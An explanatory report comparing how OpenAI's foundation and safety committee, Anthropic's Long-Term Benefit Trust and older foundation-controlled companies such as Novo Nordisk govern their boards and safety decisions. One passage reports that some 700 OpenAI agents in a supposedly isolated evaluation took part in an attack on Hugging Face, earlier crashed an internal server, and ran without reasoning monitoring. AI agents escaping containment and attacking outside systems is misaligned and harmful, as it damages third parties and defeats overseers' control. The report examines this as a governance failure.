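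Even then, shareholders could remove only three of the current nine directors in a year, and the foundation would choose the replacements. The coalition worries that investors could use the rule to remove directors they consider too attached to the mission. Nearly all investors would have to agree, which is unlikely in an ordinary dispute but less unlikely in a crisis like the one in 2023.

### Safety decisions and the committee that can stop a release

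OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The California Attorney General's memorandum expressly rules out considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" in those decisions. On all other issues, directors have the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision where profit and the mission could conflict but the mission-only rule would not apply.

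The foundation oversees how the whole group develops and deploys models mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The committee is part of the foundation's board, so its members need not be directors of the company.

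The committee's chair cannot be one of the company's directors. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and must receive all the information the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they learn about safety and security. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as the first chair under the new structure.

The extent of this power is unclear. OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. A September 2024 resolution details the committee's authority, but neither it nor the contract with the company has been published. The foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and removing the power to halt releases would breach the memorandum.

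### Eleven people on two boards

After Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026, the foundation had eleven directors and OpenAI Group had nine, all of whom also sit on the foundation's board. The last column of the table gives the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain identified shortly before Christiano joined.

| Director | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
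|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Director | Director and chief executive | Invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Director | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Director | None listed |
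| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Director | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Director | None listed |
| David Vélez | Director | Director | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Director | Director | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Zico Kolter | Director; chairs the safety committee | Non-voting observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Director; on the safety committee | Non-voting observer | Joined after the list |

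Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince leads the financial services company BNY and was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said they had used technology to reshape financial services and that their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people. They are plausible choices for a company preparing to go public, but neither has a background in AI safety.

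Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

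As observers, Kolter and Christiano can follow the company board's discussions but cannot vote. The memorandum guarantees only the committee's chair access to meetings and information, so Christiano's access depends on OpenAI's own arrangements.

Christiano's appointment also bears on a deadline in the California Attorney General's memorandum. By late October 2026, "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair must serve only on the foundation's board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not. That reading seems too strict, and Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to fill the place with a new director who had relevant expertise. But adding Christiano left all the company's directors on both boards, whereas moving a sitting director would have taken one person off the company's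 board.

The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. Altman is the only employee on the board, so eight of the nine directors meet the first condition. The company's board itself decides whether a director's relationships violate the second. Not For Private Gain lists ties for six of the ten foundation directors then serving and considers the independence requirement "potentially" unmet. Some of these ties matter more than others. A company that builds its chatbots on OpenAI's models, for example, probably has more to lose from a quarrel with OpenAI than a large bank that buys some of OpenAI's services.

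### Directors who oversee themselves

If the company's directors neglect the mission, the foundation's board is supposed to replace them. But nine of the foundation board's eleven members are also company directors, so they would be judging their own conduct. If all eleven vote, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of those nine to decide that they had acted wrongly as company directors for a majority to favor replacement.

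OpenAI chose this overlap deliberately, saying it keeps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance". The events of 2023 partly support that argument, because a foundation board that met separately from the company's could end up as poorly informed as the old board was. Two boards with different members might also disagree publicly about a release, leaving employees and investors unsure which would prevail. On safety questions, directors have the same legal duty on both boards, so their duties do not conflict.

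OpenAI already has another way to keep foundation directors informed, which weakens the argument from information. Kolter can hear everything the company's board hears without being a member. The company could give other foundation directors the same access instead of votes on its board. If six of the foundation's eleven directors had this arrangement, a majority of the foundation's board would not have taken part in the company's decisions.

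The risk of conflict between separate boards is harder to dismiss, but the foundation's power to overrule the company matters only when the two disagree. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that if the shared directors were loyal primarily to the company, the power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". Transformer went further and described the foundation's directors as people who largely defer to Altman. That is a judgment about individuals, and the board has since changed, but only an actual disagreement could prove it wrong.

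Even with separate boards, the foundation's directors would have a commercial incentive, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI Group and a higher share price means more money for research on diseases. The coalition is particularly worried about the warrant, since a reward for a tenfold rise in the share price within a fixed period could make the foundation favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. OpenAI sees the link between the foundation's resources and the company's growth as an advantage.

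### How many votes it takes to dismiss Altman

Altman may be harder to remove as chief executive than as a director. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reported that bylaws adopted during the restructuring require a vote of two thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks attributes this to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, in court documents released on 10 May 2026.

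This is second-hand evidence of an analysis that one side in a lawsuit paid for, and the newsletter's numbers do not quite match its description of the rule. OpenAI Group then had seven voting directors, six of whom were not employees. Two thirds of six is four, so Altman would have needed the support of three of the six to avoid removal. The newsletter put the number at two besides himself, which would be correct if the bylaw required more than two thirds, or if it counted all seven directors, including Altman.

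The current board has eight non-employee directors. Dismissing Altman would take the votes of two thirds of them, or at least six, so any three could keep him in office. Kolter and Christiano would have no vote because neither is a director of the company.

The foundation could get around the rule by removing the company directors who were protecting Altman and appointing others willing to dismiss him. This would take an ordinary majority of its board, six of eleven if everyone votes, unless the foundation's bylaws require more. But it would involve two steps, while the 2023 board needed one, and at least four of the six votes would have to come from directors who also sit on the company's board.

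There is some case for a higher threshold after the hasty dismissal of 2023, but it also lets a minority of directors keep a chief executive whom most of the board no longer trusts. The newsletter cites a finding that just over a third of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, have supermajority rules, which most governance organizations regard as a form of entrenchment. The comparison is loose, because those rules usually apply to shareholder votes.

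### What the committee has done so far

The best evidence that the foundation uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain's report from the transcript, he said the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed. He said that many other times it had caused delays by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

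So the committee does more than approve what managers propose. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The absence of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays did the company little harm. By Kolter's account, the committee had not yet faced the kind of opposition that reversed the board's decision in 2023.

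A harder case came that July, when some 700 OpenAI agents, running in an evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The coalition's chronology shows several earlier points when someone might have intervened. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

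These were decisions about safety and security, where the foundation had kept the most control. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but these agents did their damage before any release. Its remit also covers model development, so it could have asked how OpenAI was isolating its agents, but only if it knew there was a reason to ask. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

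In August OpenAI thought its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, and it paused a significant number of their training and evaluation workloads until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September Not For Private Gain was still asking what, if anything, the committee had done in response to the summer's incidents, so there is no good reason to credit the committee with the pause.

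Part-time directors would struggle to supervise a company with thousands of employees even if they received every report. The coalition found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation's first full-time employees arrived only in March 2026, mostly to make grants and run general operations, and it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be weak evidence about the committee, but it is still an odd way to describe a body with the power to halt the company's releases.

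### Giving up control, and selling shares to the public

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the foundation's board can decide to give up the foundation's Class N shares. The foundation would then lose its sole right to appoint directors. It would also lose its veto over changes to the company's mission and governance guidelines, mergers, sales of material assets, and most new stock with a vote on directors (stock issued in acquisitions is exempt). The memorandum does not specify who would then elect directors, so the shareholders would elect them under Delaware's default rule.

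The memorandum does not make the mission-only duty in safety decisions depend on the Class N shares, so the duty would not lapse at once. But the foundation could no longer use those shares to block an amendment that removed the duty.

If the way OpenAI's board is chosen changes, it will most likely be when the company lists on the stock market. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner, according to a CNBC report that Not For Private Gain cites. By September, the company had not amended its certificate, and no planned change to the Class N shares was public. The coalition wants OpenAI to confirm that both those shares and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

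OpenAI could list its shares on a stock exchange without ending the foundation's control. A company whose directors are all chosen by one shareholder would probably qualify as a controlled company, which stock exchanges exempt from some rules on independent directors. The exemption would matter less than usual for OpenAI because the memorandum separately requires a majority of independent directors and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations. Listing would also lower the shareholding needed to sue over the directors' balancing duty.

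### Attorneys general as enforcers

Under the December 2024 plan, only shareholders could have acted if the company grossly disregarded its mission. Because the foundation kept control, the attorneys general can still sue if its directors breach their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that such a breach could include appointing company directors who undermine the mission, or allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

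The California Attorney General's memorandum also requires members of the foundation's board to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available at least quarterly. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a transaction and charge the reasonable cost to the foundation.

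The right to notice does not give the attorney general a veto. An attorney general who objects must persuade OpenAI or go to court, and may have only three weeks to prepare. The list does not name giving up the Class N shares, though that would probably count as a change of control. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Only the attorney general and the foundation are parties to it, so employees and users will probably have to rely on a public official to act. Musk's lawsuit did not give them another option. Bloomberg Tax's *Elon Musk Loses Case Against Sam Altman Over OpenAI’s Overhaul* (2026) reports that the jury found he had waited too long to sue. The verdict therefore did not establish whether the company had kept to its mission.

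OpenAI argues that the restructuring lets it raise money and attract staff while keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" (*Built to benefit everyone*). In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called the result contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. By September 2026 it was more worried about how OpenAI was using the structure. Of twenty commitments to the attorneys general, it rated five as met and eight as "presumed" met, mostly because the evidence was not public. It considered three potentially breached: the mission-only duty, the promise of adequate resources for the foundation, and the independent majority.

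Some of that evidence may appear in the company's first report on its progress toward the mission, due around the end of October 2026. The memorandum requires the company to publish such a report at least once a year, which goes beyond Delaware's statute. The coalition has asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee intervened, what staff it has, and what, if anything, it was told before the attack on Hugging Face.

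## Anthropic's trust and the majority it elects

Anthropic also lets a body other than its investors choose most of its directors. Its seven founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to elect part of the board. The trustees do not sit on that board, so unlike OpenAI's directors, they do not supervise their own work. Under the rules in force when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the trust elects four of the seven directors, but it is weaker than OpenAI's equivalent body in that it needs a board committee's consent to appoint or remove any of the four.

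### How the trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can serve a goal instead of named beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues explain that its purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and with the interests of the people its conduct affects.

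The trust holds a single share of Class T common stock. The share carries no claim on profits and the trustees cannot sell it, but it lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors, known as Class T directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees vote as a unit because there is only one share. A trustee in the minority therefore cannot cast a fifth of the votes for a different candidate.

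The trust has places for five trustees, who hold no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the sitting trustees have elected their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Like OpenAI's old board, the trust appoints its own members, but it elects directors instead of running a company. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a form of accountability, because each trustee faces frequent re-evaluation by the others, but nobody outside the trust has a vote in that re-evaluation.

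When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that the public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh interests besides those of shareholders, but that directors still depend on shareholders for their seats and are often paid in shares. The trust was meant to give directors an incentive to consider those other interests, since most of them would have to satisfy the trustees to keep their seats.

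Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in its ordinary business. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign states, even if a rival might launch first.

### From one seat to four

The trust could at first elect one of five directors. It was to gain a second seat and then a third, enough for a majority, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years whatever happened. Anthropic chose a slow start to give itself time to correct an untested design, and because it thought that young companies work best with simple governance, while mature ones affect more outsiders and need more checks. At the same time, Anthropic gave its newer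 investors a board seat.

Under the more exact timetable in the certificate of incorporation, the last step was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. These terms appear in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, whose author obtained the document from the State of Delaware.

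TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year. If the board had made its determination at the end of that month, the trust would have gained its third seat at the end of January 2025. The trust's directors became a majority only in 2026, at least eleven months after that date but still within the four years.

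Two things could explain the gap. The eight months started when the board made its determination, not when the money arrived, and the board may not have counted investments that Amazon and Google had promised but not yet paid. The trustees may also have been slow to use their rights. In 2024 the LessWrong post criticized them for not replacing two trustees who had left or filling an empty seat on Anthropic's board.

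In 2024 the trust elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, who left the board in May 2026. It also chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It probably chose Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House, as well. Hastings was the lead independent director by the time of the listing.

The ban on a financial stake applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect, so the people who vote on a model's release may have one. Hastings has 9,410 shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth in the offering. Liddell proposed to buy about $3 million worth. Hastings would not profit personally from his fund's shares because the fund is charitable.

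### Five classes of stock

Before listing, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and on a close reading of the prospectus by thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (An S-1 is the registration document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public.)

| Class | Holder | What it votes on | Share of profits |
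|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, including the directors outside Class T, with one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | The same general matters as Class A, with 50.1 percent of the total vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
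| T | The trust | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares keep two of its largest suppliers of computing power from voting. If the suppliers sell the shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A stock and regain their votes. Class N shares at OpenAI are almost the opposite, since they give the foundation its power to appoint the board.

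Google and Amazon still have influence without votes. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that run for seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. It must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion however much computing it uses. Anthropic would still owe that money if its directors chose to slow the training of new models, even though the trust can protect those directors from a shareholder revolt.

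### The seventh director

The trust elects three of the seven directors outright. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have most of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but Head Topics reports that this person cannot take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Head Topics uses AI to edit other outlets' stories, so its details deserve some caution. However, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the company, gave a similar account to *The New York Times*, in an article The Irish Times reprinted as *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). He said that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments.

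Neither the trust nor the founders can fill the seventh seat alone, so they have to agree on someone. Once that director is in office, the trust alone cannot remove them, so they can side with the founders in a dispute without risking the seat.

If the two sides cannot agree and the seat stays empty, the board has six members. The trust's three directors can then block any proposal that needs the board's approval, such as a merger, because a tie is not a majority. But they cannot order the company to do anything without another director's vote. If managers already have authority to release a model, a tied vote will not stop them.

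The number of trustees needed to exercise this power depends on the majority their voting rule requires, which neither Anthropic's announcement nor Morley and colleagues' article states. If a simple majority is enough, three of five trustees can fill three board seats and nominate the candidate for the fourth. The same three could replace the other two trustees within a year, as their terms ended. In the weeks before October 2026 the trust had only three members, so two could have made these decisions if only a majority of those in office was needed.

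Three trustees is a small number for a company expected to be worth more than $1.4 trillion at its listing. It is one fewer than the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, but the trustees choose directors, while OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive directly.

### Why the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive

Soon after OpenAI's crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or dismiss any other employee. Only the board or the managers under it can do that.

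Suppose the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but most directors supported him. A majority of the trustees could remove the three directors they control outright and elect three willing to dismiss him. If all seven directors vote and Delaware's default rule applies, those three need a fourth vote. It would have to come from either the seventh director, whom the trust cannot replace without the nominating committee's consent, or one of the directors whom the founders' votes keep in office. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the board's chair, are both directors, and she also sits on the nominating committee.

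Under the 2023 plan, the trustees would not have needed that fourth vote. They would have elected three of five directors without a committee, and those three could have dismissed Amodei by themselves. Fried told *The New York Times* that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change the company's governance. That description is fair when the founders and the trustees agree, but in a conflict over who runs the company, the change could decide the outcome.

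In November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether OpenAI's crisis could happen there too, and Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the trust, told TheWrap that she could see something similar happening at the company, although it had put stability first. Israel was right that trustees cannot fire anyone, but the directors can, and a board that dismissed Amodei would depend on its staff and suppliers as much as OpenAI's did. The extra step of electing directors makes a hasty dismissal less likely, but it does not make a disputed one easier to carry out.

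### Changing or ending the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways Anthropic could amend the trust's terms under the original rules. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. That limit makes sense, because trustees who had chosen most of the directors could otherwise have asked them to approve more powers for the trustees. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

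Anthropic calls this last option a "failsafe". It believes stockholders need a way to correct the arrangement because companies rarely get one like it right on the first try. It also believes the arrangement must be hard to undo when the stakes are high, so the required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. The 2023 announcement gave no percentage.

The example of Ben & Jerry's supports the case for some kind of override. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the ice-cream maker had an "ill-considered arrangement" under which its guardians could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt the parent company, Unilever, and nobody could easily remove them. Trustees who choose their own successors could go wrong in the same way, and without an override investors would have to prove in court that the trustees had broken the rules.

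The main early criticism was that outsiders could not tell how strong the stockholders' override was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms the company had not published. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

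The certificate of incorporation addressed part of this criticism. According to the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the trust's rights in the certificate required a stockholder vote and the support of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so any two directors could block a change. The post predicted that this rule would give the trust a lot of independence once it elected three of the five directors, but two would already have been enough if they were loyal to the trust.

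Besides the certificate, a separate trust agreement contains the trustees' own rules. The post's author, who could not see it, suspected that it held most of the company's power over the trust. Morley and colleagues say that the agreement lets the company enforce the trust, and gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It does not give that right to members of the public, for whose benefit the trust exists. A lawsuit would probably require some breach of the trustees' duties, so this is not a general power to overrule them. But the trust is supposed to check the same people who can sue, and they have strong reason to sue trustees who are too strict with the company and very little reason to sue trustees who are too lenient.

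The balance of power changed again before the listing. In 2024, critics worried that stockholders might abolish the trust, but two of the largest outside investors, Google and Amazon, now hold non-voting stock. Insiders are now best placed to override the trust, and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can do so if the employees support them.

Anthropic's employees could help or harm the mission. Some have called on the company to slow its training of new models, according to The Irish Times, and they might refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. At OpenAI, however, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against a board that said it was protecting the mission. Trustees who challenged Amodei would have to expect Anthropic's staff to side with him too.

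thezvi also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because their Class F share and the employees' Class E shares will then expire. The board will also become a staggered board at that point.

The trustees cannot sell the Class T share, but Anthropic has also planned for someone else acquiring it. According to the prospectus, as reported in a Reuters story on KSL, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. This protection is thin because the new holder would choose most of the directors, and the law gives directors wide freedom to balance profit against the public benefit.

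### What the trustees know

To choose good directors, trustees need to know how the current ones are doing. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources from Anthropic that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit.

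Those exceptions look reasonable, and the right to ask is broad, but trustees have to know what to ask for. They have other jobs, and they may not learn of a risky decision inside the company until after it has caused harm. OpenAI's safety committee may have had the same problem before the attack on Hugging Face.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Under the earlier certificate, for example, Anthropic had to give them five days to intervene before it sold or transferred stock with half or more of the total voting power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* suggests that the threshold should perhaps have been 2 percent. With a 50 percent threshold, the trustees might not be notified of a series of smaller sales that together gave someone new control of the stockholders' vote.

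Anthropic's directors are better placed to follow what happens inside the company. The board has a safety and risk committee, which at the time of the listing consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has useful experience for the job because he runs a company whose products must pass years of testing before they can be sold. Neither man has a background in AI research. KSL lists the members but does not mention a power to halt a model's release like the one OpenAI's committee has. Under Delaware law, the board could give the committee this power. If it has not, the two members would need the votes of at least two other directors to stop a release.

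### Who becomes a trustee

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both led charities, finished their terms in January 2026.

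Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined as Bahl and Robinson left. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* named him as one of four trustees in July 2026, but he had left by October. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, then filled one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He joined Shah, Bernanke, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. The other vacancy was still open four weeks before the listing.

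In 2023 critics thought the trust drew its members from too small a circle. TheWrap noted that at least two of the first five had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has long been interested in risks from AI. Some of the OpenAI directors who had just dismissed Altman also had ties to the movement.

The newer trustees come from a wider range of fields, but this has led to a different objection from thezvi, who writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise when it announced the trust. No trustee has been known mainly for AI safety research since Christiano left.

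Anthropic and its trustees argue that trustees now need experience of public institutions. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was becoming a decisive factor in competition between countries and that the trust needed leaders who understood this, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Daniela Amodei expected Bernanke to help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

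A former central banker can be a useful trustee, because the trustees' main task is to judge directors and someone with that background has seen how boards behave under pressure. But if managers insist that a model is safe and some of their own researchers disagree, at least one trustee has to be able to tell whether the directors asked the right questions. One AI specialist among the five would probably be enough, and the trust had an empty seat.

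The way the trustees choose their successors is unlikely to correct such a gap. Only the trustees vote, and the only people they must consult are the directors and the chief executive. None of those consulted can veto a candidate, but trustees who want a good working relationship will hesitate to elect somebody the chief executive strongly opposes. Users, employees and independent safety researchers have no formal way to propose a candidate.

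### No public disagreement so far

There is no publicly known case in which the trust has removed a director or opposed Anthropic's management. Anthropic expected the trustees to leave everyday decisions alone, and they also advise management in private, where a warning could change a decision without becoming public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the trustees have agreed with management, influenced it privately, or not dared to object.

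Investors do not seem to have been very worried about Anthropic's governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and The Irish Times reports that few asked about it. Underwood considers the structure a crucial asset and believes the company will choose safety over making money. The managers may have believed this too and bought anyway, or they may have doubted the trust would ever cost them much.

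Safety advocates are pressing Anthropic to train new models more slowly, which is the sort of question the trust was set up for. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Slowing down alone would be very costly, and the trustees could not make that decision themselves. They could only elect directors who favoured it, and those directors would still be one vote short.

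## Older companies controlled by foundations and trusts

Foundations and trusts like those at OpenAI and Anthropic have controlled some older companies for decades, and two of these companies have had public disputes over that control. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out more than half the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell the company, but Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the sale.

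### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a self-governing Danish nonprofit that aims to give its companies a stable basis for their business and research, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It holds its shares in Novo Nordisk through Novo Holdings, an investment company it wholly owns.

Novo Nordisk has two share classes. An A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same nominal value. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, while the B shares trade in Copenhagen and New York. The A shares make up about 24 percent of the capital but carry about 76 percent of the votes. Novo Holdings also owns some B shares, which bring its total to 28.05 percent of the capital and 77.28 percent of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

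OpenAI's foundation can decide to give up its special shares, and California's attorney general has only a right to notice. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles of association forbid it to sell its A shares or give up their extra votes, and a Danish foundation cannot change its articles alone. Bech-Bruun's *New Rules For Commercial Foundations* (2026), a law firm's summary of that year's reform, explains that the Danish Business Authority must approve any change to a foundation's purpose, and can do so only if the existing purpose has become inappropriate, or impossible or difficult to fulfil.

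### The dispute of autumn 2025

Novo Nordisk became Europe's most valuable company after it launched the weight-loss drug Wegovy in 2021. It then lost ground to Eli Lilly in the United States, and by October 2025 its shares had fallen 56 percent in a year. That summer the company replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar, who soon announced 9,000 job cuts. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, had pressed for a quick appointment. He had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016 and now joined its board as an observer.

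The foundation and the board agreed on Doustdar and his plan, but not on who should oversee him. Novo Nordisk (2025) said that the board had proposed adding a few people with particular skills while keeping some continuity, and that the foundation wanted much more extensive changes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) also wanted new directors as soon as possible rather than at the annual meeting the following March. Sørensen told analysts, "It was a matter of speed and scope, basically, that we disagreed on," according to *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change* (Hipwell and Parker, 2025). He thought the old board had been too slow to recognize how the American market was changing.

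On 21 October the board's chair, Helge Lund, announced that he, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting. They knew the foundation held a majority of the votes, so it did not have to win a contested election. In his statement, Lund gave that majority as one reason for calling the meeting.

On 14 November the shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair, and two other new directors. Five members of the old board stayed, namely Kasim Kutay, who runs Novo Holdings, and four members chosen by employees. Sørensen remained chair of the foundation, so he now led both the company's board and the body that could replace it. No one had held both positions before. He said he would stay for two or three years and find a successor. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over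 leadership* reports that he told investors the foundation did not want to govern this way in future.

Investors were divided. The shares fell 2.4 percent on the day of the announcement. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79 percent, abstained in the November vote, as Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025) had reported it would. *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026) reported that the fund planned to abstain again when Sørensen stood for re-election in March 2026, this time citing concerns about shareholder protection. CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, opposed the overhaul. But Markus Manns, a portfolio manager at Union Investment, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the company had made strategic missteps and that shareholders might accept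 worse governance for a while. Shareholders other than the foundation could not change the result, because together they had less than 23 percent of the votes.

The sharpest criticism came from Majken Schultz, chair of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer. In *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026), she said she would never do what Sørensen had done, and that the affair had made her foundation more certain of its opposite approach. She wants the brewer's board to understand any "red lines" the foundation has. That also seems sensible for a trust concerned with safety, because directors who know what would get them removed may change course before that happens.

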